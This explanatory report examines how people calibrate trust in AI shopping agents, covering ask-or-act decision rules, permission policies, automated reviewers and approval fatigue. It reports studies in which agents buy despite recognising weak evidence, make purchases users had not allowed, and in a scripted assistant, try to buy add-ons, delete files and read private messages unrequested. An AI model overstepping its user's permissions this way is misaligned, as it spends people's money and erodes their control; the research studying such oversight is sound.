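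Many shopping questions have right answers. Ruth can check whether the shoes are size 8, whether returns are free and whether another shop sells the same pair for less. Whether these are the best shoes for her is harder to score, partly because the agent's descriptions may change what she wants. So it makes sense to measure calibration for prices, facts and limits, and to be more careful with matters of taste. For AI-assisted property search, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) recommends comparing how often people accept a suggestion with how well the homes later suit them. If people often accepted suggestions that later suited them poorly, that would suggest they rely on the agent too much.

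### Why shopping is a poor teacher

People can learn how good their agent is from mistakes they can see, such as a wrong size or a late delivery. It is harder for them to judge how well it negotiates, because they never see the deal a better agent would have got. In Project Deal, people showed little sign of noticing that a weaker model had cost them money.

Suppose her agent overpays by an average of $2.50 per purchase, close to the gap between the two models in that pilot. Suppose also that Ruth knows a fair benchmark price for everything she buys, and that the difference between her price and the benchmark varies with a standard deviation of $15 because of sales, stock levels and luck. The number of purchases she needs to detect the loss is

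*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 15 / 2.50)² ≈ 280

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which limits false alarms, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real loss. At one purchase a week, Ruth would need more than five years to make enough purchases, and her provider would have replaced the model long before then.

That calculation is optimistic because it assumes a benchmark for every purchase, which people rarely have. If Ruth compared two agents by giving each different purchases, with the same spread in prices, she would need about 560 purchases per agent. Because the loss is squared in the formula, detecting a loss half as large takes four times as many purchases.

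A provider with a million customers could collect data on 280 purchases in minutes. It may therefore have evidence that its agent overpays, but little reason to publish it.

Ruth's trust will depend mostly on the failures she notices. Lee and See report that a machine's worst behaviour tends to shape people's trust in it, and that a small, unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large, constant one. Ruth can't see a steady overcharge of $2.50, so she could easily keep an agent that overpays every time and drop one that bargains well but once sent her the wrong size.

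Ruth may also find it hard to correct that mistake. People can keep checking a machine's advice without following it, but they can't see how well a machine acts unless they let it act. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust doesn't fully recover after an unreliable machine improves. If Ruth stops letting her agent buy things, she won't find out that next year's version is better.

### An advisor, a coach or a delegate

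In *Choose Your Agent*, the bargaining experiment with three roles for an AI, participants decided on every turn whether to use the AI's help. The 243 participants played in groups of three, each with coloured chips, and knew only what the colours were worth to themselves. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software chose one of them at random to make the trade. The game ended after nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on how much the value of their chips had grown.

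Everyone played three games in random order, with an advisor in one, a coach in another and a delegate in the third. Players could edit or reject the advisor's suggestions, but they could not veto the delegate's moves. All three roles used Gemini 2.5 Flash. In simulations, groups of only these agents had achieved 59.5% of the largest possible gain, compared with 53.7% for groups of people in an earlier study. The instructions didn't mention this advantage.

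Afterwards, participants chose which kind of help they would want in another game. The table compares their answers with the change in the group's gain relative to the earlier groups without AI. The change is in percentage points of the largest possible gain.

| Help available | Preferred by | Change in group's gain | *p* before correction | *p* after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.6 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
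| Coach | 15% | +2.6 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI at all.

The paper's abstract states that groups gained significantly only when they had access to the delegate. That gain is significant when the comparison is tested alone, but not after the standard correction for making three comparisons, which raises the odds of a significant result by chance. The estimates are also imprecise, with plausible ranges of about +1 to +16 points for the delegate and −7 to +8 for the advisor, so the advisor may have helped too. Individual players gained less from having a delegate available, 2.8 points on their own scale, and that gain was not significant even before correction.

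### How people filtered the advice

The researchers attribute the difference to a "human filter". With the advisor, people asked for help on only 55% of their own proposals. They sent 71% of its suggestions unchanged, and when they edited one, they made the trade smaller more often than larger. The coach had even less influence. Only 30.5% of users changed an offer after its feedback, and users kept 96% of their decisions to accept or decline, even when the coach recommended the opposite.

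This filtering probably made them worse off. In games with the advisor, completed trades that began with its help created about 20% more value for the two traders than trades people proposed alone.

But the filter can't explain most of the delegate's advantage. Advisor games produced 158 completed trades with AI help and delegate games produced 160, and their average value was almost the same. The large difference was in the trades people proposed by themselves, which were more numerous and more valuable in delegate games. By these figures, the trades people proposed by themselves account for nearly nine tenths of the extra value.

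The researchers suggest that the delegate's good offers improved the whole market, benefiting even players who didn't use it. Players who never used the delegate for a proposal gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier human-only games, and did slightly better than those who used it. If the researchers are right, Tom could benefit from other people's agents without having one himself. However, the result narrowly missed statistical significance before correction (*p* = 0.054) and was not significant afterwards (*p* = 0.16). Players also chose whether to use the delegate, so the better bargainers may have preferred to make their own proposals. The researchers acknowledge this, and point out that players who ignored the advisor saw no similar gain, although advisor games had just as many good AI trades.

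The design also favoured the delegate. The AI took about 11 seconds of a 60-second turn to respond. People with an advisor or a coach had to read the advice and act on it in the time left, while the delegate moved at once. Players also didn't know when others were using AI, and they might have been warier of the AI's offers if they had known.

The game is very different from selling a bicycle because players had exact values for every chip, couldn't bargain freely in words and had no relationship to protect. People tended to propose smaller, more even swaps, which reduced the gains in a nine-turn game but might be sensible between colleagues who will trade again.

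The preference for an advisor doesn't show that people misjudged the AI either, because they may have valued control for its own sake. One participant praised the advisor because "I still have full control." People also had little chance to find out which kind of help worked best, since they played one game with each kind and never saw how the same game would have gone with another. The safer conclusion is that people's preferences are a poor guide to which kind of help earns them the most.

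### Beliefs that move slowly and spill over

People might judge an agent more accurately if they saw the right answer every time. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 people and three tasks. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in random order. In each round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

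Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The researchers took the correct step from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In this setting, the step is

(result − current belief) / (weight of earlier evidence + number of results seen)

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose Ruth is 80% confident in her agent, and her confidence carries the weight of nine earlier purchases. After one failure, her belief should change by (0 − 0.8) / (9 + 1) = −0.08, to 72%. Someone who moved half as far would still be at 76%.

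The exact figure of one half is somewhat uncertain. Biswas and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to earlier evidence by asking what that person would believe after an imaginary right or wrong answer. These guesses are noisy, which can make people look slower to learn than they are. The strictest analysis could use fewer than half of the 7,200 rounds, though looser rules gave almost the same result.

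Trust also carried over between unrelated tasks. People who trusted the AI 10 points more at the end of one task began the next with about 3 points more trust. Biswas and colleagues treat it as rational to reset trust completely before each task, which seems too strict. If Ruth's agent makes careless mistakes in her emails, that is some evidence about how carefully it will read a returns policy. But the evidence is weak, and a company could use well-written emails to get Ruth to trust its agent with her money.

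Other evidence suggests that people can trust an agent more with some tasks than with others. Pochampally (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, found that students using a general-purpose agent gave it wide freedom for advice and low-stakes jobs but trusted it much less to send an email. In the industrial studies that Lee and See reviewed, a fault in one controller didn't reduce trust in other controllers that worked independently. These findings can be consistent with the earlier ones if people judge tasks separately when the risks or the machines are visibly different, and otherwise rely on a general impression. When an assistant edits text, plans trips and buys shoes in the same chat window, people see few signs that it is better at some of these tasks than others.

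Participants were more willing to let the AI answer when they thought it was more accurate, and less willing when they were confident in their own ability. People who generally trusted automation more also began with higher expectations of the AI, by about 8 points out of 100 for each point of trust on a five-point scale. Two people could therefore see the same results from the same agent and still rely on it to very different degrees.

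### Which aids are likely to help

None of these studies tested a calibration aid on people who were delegating real purchases. The case for each aid depends on whether it gives people information they lack, which a more detailed or attractive presentation often doesn't. Lee and See cite research in which pilots followed a system's advice more blindly when the advice came with detailed pictures.

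Comparison prices address the biggest gap, because they show Ruth something about the deal she didn't get. They also make small losses easier to detect. If close comparisons for the same product cut the unexplained variation from $15 to $5, the number of purchases needed in the earlier calculation falls from about 280 to 32. The comparison has to include delivery and come from a source other than the agent, because the agent might have missed the cheaper shop. Comparisons work less well for second-hand bicycles, because no two are in quite the same condition.

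Independent tests can go further, since testers can give several agents the same shopping list and compare the results. They can also make enough purchases to detect losses that no single customer would notice, though small tests won't do this. Visa's autumn test sent each agent on only 15 shopping trips, so each agent's success rate could easily be off by 25 percentage points. A test also goes out of date when the provider changes the model, and its average may not apply to customers with unusual needs, such as hard-to-fit feet. Even so, independent tests and comparison prices seem the most promising aids, because both measure the agent against an outside standard.

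Lee and See recommend showing a machine's past performance, and Biswas and colleagues suggest a running count such as "8/10". A track record should cover one type of task at a time, because an agent that buys coffee well may not buy shoes well. It should also include enough cases, since eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The definition of success matters too, because if the provider counts every order without a complaint as a success, an agent that overpays without users noticing will have a perfect record.

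A trial period will usually expose a bad agent, but passing one is weak evidence that an agent is good. An agent that fails 43% of the time, as the agents in Visa's test did on average, has a 94% chance of failing at least once in five independent tasks. One that fails 5% of the time has a 77% chance of completing all five, as does a slightly overpriced agent with the same failure rate. A lucky trial could even do harm, because first experiences have a lasting effect on trust and people revise their beliefs slowly. Ruth would spend less to learn how good the agent is if she had it recommend shoes for a while before it bought any, and compared its choices with her own.

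Stated uncertainty helps only if it is accurate. An agent that reports being 80% sure should be right about 80% of the time. Independent testers could check this, but Ruth could not. Some older evidence supports honest warnings. Lee and See describe an experiment in which pilots who knew an aircraft-tracking aid was imperfect divided their attention better between the aid and the raw data. For shopping, a specific statement is probably more useful than a percentage. Ruth would know what to check if the agent said "I couldn't confirm that these come in a wide fitting", whereas "80% sure" could refer to the width, the price or whether she will like the colour.

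## When the agent should stop and ask

If an agent can't confirm whether a pair of shoes comes in a wide fitting, it has to choose whether to buy them, ask Ruth, or leave them alone.

Designers of office software faced the same choice long before agents could spend money. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and on how helpful or disruptive each response would be, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. An unwanted calendar window bothers people more when they are concentrating, so Horvitz argues that software should require a higher probability before acting at those times. Users could also set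 the probabilities at which LookOut would ask or act.

### The ask-or-act rule

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for purchases. It needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the purchase is wrong
- *L*, the loss if it is wrong
- *q*, the chance that Ruth catches the error if the agent asks her
- *c*, the cost of interrupting her

If the agent buys without asking, Ruth's expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks first, she pays *c* every time, and she still suffers the loss when she misses the error. Asking is therefore better when

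*c* + (1 − *q*) × *p* × *L* < *p* × *L*

which simplifies to

*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of being wrong, Ruth would catch 80% of its errors, and an interruption costs her $1. If she can return the shoes for $8 in postage, asking saves her 0.1 × 0.8 × $8 = $0.64 on average. That is less than $1, so the agent should buy without asking. If the shoes cost $60 and can't be returned, asking saves her 0.1 × 0.8 × $60 = $4.80 on average, so the agent should ask.

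Horvitz's third option, doing nothing, matters when the agent is probably wrong. Suppose the right pair would be worth $30 more to Ruth than it costs. Asking then beats leaving the shoes alone as long as

(1 − *p*) × $30 − (1 − *q*) × *p* × *L* − *c* > 0

With the same *q* and *c* as before, the best action depends on *p* as follows.

| | Buy | Ask | Leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returnable, *L* = $8 | *p* below 16% | 16% to 92% | Above 92% |
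| Final sale, *L* = $60 | *p* below 2% | 2% to 69% | Above 69% |

A single confidence threshold can't produce this table. An agent that asks whenever it is less than 90% sure would ask too often about the returnable shoes and not often enough about the final sale.

The rule assumes that Ruth never turns down a good pair, although people in the bargaining experiment with three AI roles often changed or ignored good proposals. If she wrongly rejected 5% of good pairs, and each rejection cost her $10 worth of further searching, asking would cost another $0.45 (0.05 × 0.9 × $10). That changes neither answer here but would change the answer in a close case. Frequent questions also lower *q* through approval fatigue, the decline in attention from answering many permission requests.

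### Changing one thing at a time

*Preference Is Not Permission*, the October 2026 study by Shimizu and colleagues, tests whether agents respond to four grounds for caution, each of which affects the rule. Missing evidence about the product raises *p*. A final sale raises *L*. A high price also raises *L*, while an unexplained bargain raises *p*. Real urgency raises *c* because the shoes may sell out while the agent waits for an answer, but a false claim that only two pairs are left is a reason to distrust the seller.

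The researchers took customers' recurring complaints, such as poor fit, from real Amazon clothing reviews and Booking.com hotel reviews. An AI model then wrote a short product card around each complaint. In the base version, everything favours buying, because the item suits the shopper's taste, the product information settles their usual concern, they can return it, the price is normal and it is in stock. Most of the other versions change one of these features and keep the product and the request the same, so any change in the agent's behaviour must come from that feature. A few combine two or more warning signs.

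Sixteen models from four companies decided what to do with the cards. The researchers also varied the user's standing instruction in five steps, from buying only when confident to "Just buy the best match and take care of it yourself". The table shows results for clothing, averaged over the models. Putting an item in the cart counts as a purchase, but almost all of these agents went on to checkout or payment.

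| The offer | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Reviews conflict or say nothing about the shopper's concern | Held back 100% of the time under the most cautious instruction, 60% under the most permissive |
| Final sale | Held back 92% of the time under the most cautious instruction, 17% under the most permissive |
| Price from 12% to 90% of the shopper's limit | Bought 91% to 99% of the time under the three more permissive instructions |
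| Price 20% above the limit | Bought 0.4% of the time |
| Poor match with the shopper's taste | Bought 89% of the time |

When evidence was missing, individual models differed widely from the average. Under the most permissive instruction, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models still held back from buying nearly every time, while the smaller "mini" models almost never did. When the evidence was weak, a low-stock notice raised purchases under the same instruction by another 12 percentage points on average, and by up to 40 points for one model.

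The agents often noticed that the evidence was weak but bought anyway. Each agent also had to report whether the product information was missing, conflicting or sufficient, and in 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the agent reported that it was missing or conflicting. That was enough for the agent to see that *p* was high.

The models failed differently when a product was a poor match for the shopper's taste. They usually judged the evidence adequate and bought it anyway. The prompt in this part of the study encouraged buying by telling them to complete the purchase and not to bother the user unless they had to. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini models that bought 57% to 77% of the poor matches under this prompt bought nothing when the card lacked evidence about the shopper's concern.

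The explicit budget worked best. Even models that always bought when the price was below the limit stopped when it was above. A stated number guides current agents better than a description of Ruth's taste, but some older models broke their budgets in the bargaining experiments, so she shouldn't rely on the number without a software check.

The models also rarely asked. When an unrated seller offered a deep, unexplained discount, they nearly always bought or declined outright, although people disagreed strongly about this offer. Under most conditions, the agents used "confirm first" less than any other level of authority.

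### Where people drew the line

Shimizu and colleagues asked fifteen people to judge how far an agent should go in 270 cases. Each annotator read a shopper's profile, treated it as their own, and chose the furthest action they would allow without being asked: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. One annotator judged all of the cases and the others judged 60 each, which gave four or five labels per case.

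Even when everything favoured buying, annotators withheld automatic purchase in 37 of the 63 labels, choosing "confirm first" in 33 and "don't buy" in four. Two of the annotators were among the paper's authors, but excluding their labels hardly changes the result (25 of 45).

The rule alone doesn't predict this. Returning an item on these cards cost about $8 in postage, the same as in the first worked example, where the agent should buy without asking. The annotators who wanted a question may have thought the chance of an error was above 10%, or valued avoiding the interruption at less than $1. They also never had to answer the questions they asked for, which would make asking seem less of a bother than it is.

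People may also object to an agent acting without permission even when it buys the right thing. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between agents that prepare work, agents that suggest it for review, and agents that carry it out without further confirmation. In its scenario study of 30 people, trust fell sharply after an agent acted just once more or less independently than the user wanted, even when the outcome was correct. Returning to the level the user wanted didn't necessarily restore trust.

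The ask-or-act rule treats buying without asking as harmless if the shoes fit. If Ruth would pay $0.50 to avoid having the agent buy without asking, the benefit of asking about the returnable pair rises from $0.64 to $1.14, and the agent should ask after all. A small dislike of not being asked could therefore explain many of the 37 labels, though Shimizu and colleagues didn't ask people for their reasons.

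The annotators often disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was about 0.25. Two people judging the same final-sale item gave the same answer 71% of the time, and most wanted the agent to ask first. For an item that didn't suit the shopper's taste, they agreed 34% of the time, about what you'd expect by chance if three answers were equally popular. People were also more willing to let an agent book a hotel automatically (50% of labels) than buy clothes (25%).

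A provider could therefore ask everyone before a final sale without annoying many of them, but no single setting for taste or price would suit most users. Some of the disagreement may come from people being unsure rather than having firm, different standards. The study can't separate the two because nobody judged the same card twice. The annotators also came from the researchers' own network and had no money at stake, so the 37 of 63 figure suggests that many people want to be asked but is less reliable as an estimate of how many.

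### A second model to check the evidence

The first remedy that Shimizu and colleagues tested uses a separate, cheaper model to check each purchase before the agent makes it. The checker is given the shopper's known concern and the product information, and judges whether the information settles the concern. If it doesn't, the software replaces the purchase with a question to the shopper. For example, if Ruth's last pair of shoes pinched and the listing mentions only the colour and the sole, the agent would have to ask her before buying, even if the price is good.

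When the researchers applied the checker to decisions the sixteen models had already made, it stopped every purchase with weak evidence under all five instructions. Under the most permissive instruction, it produced 181 questions, compared with 657 if the agent always asked, and only 2% of purchases with good evidence led to a question. Relying on the agent's own report of the evidence would have caught only 60% of the weak cases, so it mattered that the checker was independent of the agent.

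The checker's perfect score will not carry over to real shops, because a model from the same tier wrote the product cards and made the evidence clearly sufficient, conflicting or absent. A real listing may contain "roomy fit" in one place and "runs small" in forty reviews. Shimizu and colleagues tested five agents, without the checker, on long web-style pages. The difference in purchase rates between good and weak evidence shrank only from 65 to 57 points, so the agents' behaviour depended little on the short format. The checker has not been tested on such pages. It also looks only at evidence, so it would let a well-documented final sale through.

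### Learning one person's boundary

Since people disagree, the second remedy learns from each person separately. Shimizu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each annotator's labels. As in the mock-shop analysis of product choices, each feature of an offer adds to or subtracts from a score. Here the score *s* gives the probability that this person would allow an automatic purchase:

P(buy automatically) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*))

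Suppose a returnable pair with good evidence scores 1 for Ruth, which gives a probability of 73%. If a final sale lowers the score by 3, the probability falls to 12%, and the agent should ask.

Given 30 to 40 of a person's own labels, the method predicted whether they would allow automatic purchase in other cases with a median accuracy of 0.79, ranging from 0.61 to 0.93 across annotators. Models trained on other people's labels did worse, which suggests that at least part of the disagreement between annotators reflects stable personal standards.

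The 0.79 is less impressive than it sounds, because in a related analysis, always guessing each person's more common answer was right 68% of the time. The best version of the learned boundary had a precision of 0.65, so the person had not allowed about 35% of the purchases it would have made automatically. That share was 52% when the best combination of model and standing instruction was picked for each person instead. A learned boundary seems good enough to decide when to ask, but too inaccurate to let an agent spend much money without another safeguard.

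Few people would be willing to judge 30 imaginary offers before buying shoes. An agent could instead ask about every purchase at first and learn from the answers, but someone who shops once a week would need more than half a year to give 30 answers.

What the agent learned about clothes would also not help much with hotels. A model trained on one domain correctly predicted which of three answers a person would choose 83% to 91% of the time within that domain, but only 31% to 32% of the time in the other, which is no better than random guessing. The test used labels from only one annotator, a member of the research team, because nobody else had judged enough cases. The result is a good reason to doubt that permission transfers between domains, but it is too limited to show that it never does.

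### Giving the agent a written policy

Shimizu and colleagues also turned each annotator's labels into a short written policy for the agent, with instructions such as confirming before buying a non-returnable item. They then measured unauthorised purchases, the share of cases in which the model bought an item although the annotator had not allowed automatic purchase.

All sixteen models overreached less often with the policy. Their rates ranged from 39% to 87% of these cases without it and from 11% to 48% with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 42% to 11%, GPT-5-mini's from 74% to 20%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's, the highest in both conditions, from 87% to 48%.

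The models achieved this partly by asking in 32% of cases instead of 4%. They also missed 36% of the purchases that the annotator would have allowed, up from 15%. For returnable shoes, that is an acceptable tradeoff for fewer unwanted purchases, since missing a pair usually means only a delay for Ruth.

The researchers derived each policy from the same cases they used to test it, so this experiment measured whether models follow a policy, not whether the policy was good. Policies that people write themselves may decide fewer cases in advance. Participants in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Even the best model did not follow its policy in one in nine unauthorised cases, so software that can block the payment should enforce important rules, such as never buying a final-sale item without asking.

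### Can a model do the sum itself?

An agent could also apply the ask-or-act rule directly. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), models listed what the user might want, assigned each possibility a probability, and predicted how the user would answer each candidate question. The agent asked the best question if the expected improvement in its decision exceeded a fixed penalty for asking, and otherwise acted.

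They tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, without needing a new confidence threshold for each task. But it did worse in a guessing game when questions carried a large penalty, and at the highest penalty tested, it would have scored better by asking nothing.

A later study, *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), adapted the method for customer service and shopping, with less success. The method did not reduce the burden on users, and when the number of questions was capped, an agent using it chose less valuable questions than one without it. The two studies used different versions of the method and different tasks, so the idea may be sound but depend on how well a model estimates the value of an answer.

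Those estimates are known to be unreliable. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on decisions such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. It used the rule above with *q* = 1, which assumes that the human always catches the error. The models overestimated their own accuracy in two thirds of the conditions. They also differed greatly in how readily they asked: GPT-5-mini asked half the time when its accuracy was 53%, while Llama 4 Maverick asked half the time when its accuracy was 92%. Whether either model asks too much or too little depends on how harmful an error would be compared with the trouble of asking, but a user who switches models could get a very different number of questions without changing any settings.

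Telling the model how much worse a mistake was than a question helped, especially when the model also had time to reason. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a mistake was four times as bad as a question and gave it a reliable accuracy figure. It then made the right choice 75.8% of the time with minimal reasoning and 87.1% with more, up from 64.7%. A small model that they trained to write out the calculation got practically every case right when it was given the accuracy figure, but only about 84% when it had to invent one.

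Experiments with simulated robots suggest the same thing. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) assumes a human who answers correctly 80% of the time, and sets penalties of 10 for a wrong repair, 3 for a question and 1 for a retry. A robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time should ask, because the expected penalty is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. If its diagnosis is right 80% of the time, it should act, because the expected penalty is 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting. The models tested did not follow this rule, and a fourfold change in the penalty for a question made no difference to how often the models asked.

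Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs instead of the model's confidence. This approach suits agents that buy shoes as well as robots that drop objects. A shopping provider could record how often its agent picks the wrong shoe width when a listing doesn't mention width, use that rate as *p*, and have ordinary software do the multiplication.

### Making questions cheaper or unnecessary

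So far *c* has been $1 for every question, but some questions are more annoying than others. Zhang and colleagues give each question a score of one, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable, as when an agent asks for a price that is already on the page. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human judges who saw a difference found the higher-scoring one more tiring 75% of the time. Avoidable questions accounted for most of this, and the length of the questions hardly mattered.

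Zhang and colleagues then capped the number of questions. With one to three allowed per task, eight models kept 86% to 94% of the task score they had achieved with unlimited questions, and the burden on the user fell by 36% to 73%. The score percentages make the caps look better than they were, because agents that asked nothing already scored fairly well. A cap of one question preserved only 49% of the improvement that unlimited questions gave over asking none, and a cap of three preserved 80%.

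In shopping, asking too little was the bigger problem. Simulated shoppers held back about seven requirements on average, and even agents with no cap on questions found out only 31% of them. A cap of one question would suit Ruth if the agent asked about width, but not if it asked her to confirm her budget again. The simulated shoppers revealed only what the agent asked about, whereas a real person might volunteer the rest.

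The agent may also be able to find the answer without asking her. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) treats searching old records as a third option beside working and asking, and calculates when the agent should stop searching. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an old receipt shows Ruth's width, and each search has a 50% chance of finding that receipt if it exists. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the receipt is less likely to exist, so the second search has a 21% chance. If that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. At some point it is better to ask than to search again.

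If the agent has other work, such as comparing prices, it may do better to ask early and do that work while it waits for Ruth's reply. If one agent is buying her shoes while another sells her bicycle, one agent's question may have to wait while she answers the other's. Wang and colleagues show that no method that ranks each question separately can always choose the best order. In their simulations, a policy that accounted for how tasks delay each other reduced total costs by 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

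A shop can also reduce *L*, so that the agent needs to ask about fewer purchases. Amazon lets customers set a target price for a product and buys it automatically when the price drops to that level. Chain Store Age reports that the customer then receives a notification and can cancel for free within 24 hours. Because the customer has already picked the product, *p* is also low. For less specific jobs, Amazon's assistant can put items in the cart for the customer to review before checkout, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026).

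A notification interrupts Ruth less than a question that holds up the purchase, and it protects her about as well if she reads it in time and can see the mistake. She could catch a wrong colour or a duplicate order this way. She would notice a tight toe box only on her first long walk, probably well after the 24 hours had passed, so for shoes an ordinary right of return does more to lower *L*.

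## Approving, setting rules and watching the agent work

Suppose Ruth's agent has chosen a pair of shoes and is about to pay. Her chance of stopping a mistake depends on how the product lets her supervise the agent. The table compares four common designs.

| Form of supervision | What Ruth sees | What she decides | What she can stop or undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A request before every step | Yes or no, every time | Any step, before it happens |
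| Automated review | Only the steps that a second AI model doubts | Yes or no to those steps | The doubtful steps, but the others have already happened |
| Standing rules | Her own rules, then a request for anything she marked "ask" | Whole classes of action, in advance | Anything she marked "ask" or "never" |
| Live viewing | The agent's screen as it works | When to press stop | The next step, but not a finished one |

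People often combine approving, setting rules and watching the agent work. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits beforehand, planned jobs with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks for approval only after an irreversible step has notified the user but given her no control. It recommends judging supervision by how many errors people detect and how well they recover from them, rather than by whether the product has an approval button. Few experiments have measured this for consumers, and Yan's from August 2026 comes closest.

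### An assistant that does too much

Yan had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through one scripted day. The assistant took 18 actions as it sorted an inbox, got the user to the airport and finished planning a trip. Eleven were part of what the user had asked for, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the user's requests. The assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, add $12 of travel insurance, call the airport, announce the trip publicly, permanently delete an old timesheet, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

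Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In the second, which 44 people used, an AI reviewer let eight actions through and passed ten on to them, including all seven unrequested ones. The remaining 35 people set standing rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

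| | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approved the lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Approved the insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |

The standing rules did badly mainly because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, which left the decision to the participants. Of the 245 unrequested actions in this group, "never" rules stopped 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 went back to the participants, who approved 133 of them, or 66.8%. People who had no rules and judged every action themselves approved the same seven actions only 40.3% of the time.

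Part of that gap is a selection effect. Anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no requests from it, so the people answering were more permissive. But if we count automatic decisions as well, 60% of the unrequested actions still went ahead under standing rules. Some participants also relented after answering "never" to a similar example before the day began. They then chose "ask" as their rule and approved 24 of the 56 actions that fit this pattern.

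The experiment can't show why, but writing rules may have made people feel that someone had already vetted whatever reached them. People reported feeling highly in control in all three designs, with no reliable difference between the designs, so that feeling is poor evidence that they were protected.

An unrequested action also isn't necessarily harmful. Most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport. Excluding that call, the approval rates for the actions people saw were 32%, 40% and 61%, and the three designs ranked in the same order.

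The four categories were too broad for some decisions. "Never spend money" would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the ride the user wanted. For private information, "never" would have blocked two unrequested actions with no downside, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", perhaps because they couldn't predict what would happen that day. Narrower rules are easier to commit to. For example, a user who tells Amazon's assistant to buy a certain T-shirt at $15 or less has settled both the product and the price. Ruth could use "never add anything to the order that I didn't ask for", if her agent's software could enforce it.

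Enforcement would also be less reliable in a real product. Yan assigned each action to a category by hand for the experiment. In a separate test, an AI model sorted software tools by their descriptions and would have missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

This is one study by a single author, with a scripted day, no real money and sessions of about 11 minutes. The 20-point gap between standing rules and approving each action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap between standing rules and automated review did not. After random assignment left the standing-rules group small, Yan recruited more people into that group alone. These later recruits didn't create the result, because the 16 people originally assigned to the group already blocked 25 percentage points less than the group that approved each action. The three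 designs differ in several ways at once, so the study doesn't establish that writing rules makes people careless.

### Why people say yes

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accept 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which people stop reviewing requests carefully because they get so many. The high rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it seems, because users should accept nearly every request if nearly all of them are sensible.

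Better evidence comes from asking people how they deal with the requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully. Because people were describing their own diligence, the true figures are probably worse. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which suggests that people concentrate on requests that look risky.

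Some people let agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge, for instance because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that people give it more freedom as they gain experience.

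People can also approve a mistake while paying close attention. They may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A related problem is that they may check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained silent defects, which cause no visible error. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed such a defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Ruth could carefully study the photos, price and star rating of a pair of shoes and never notice that the listing doesn't mention width.

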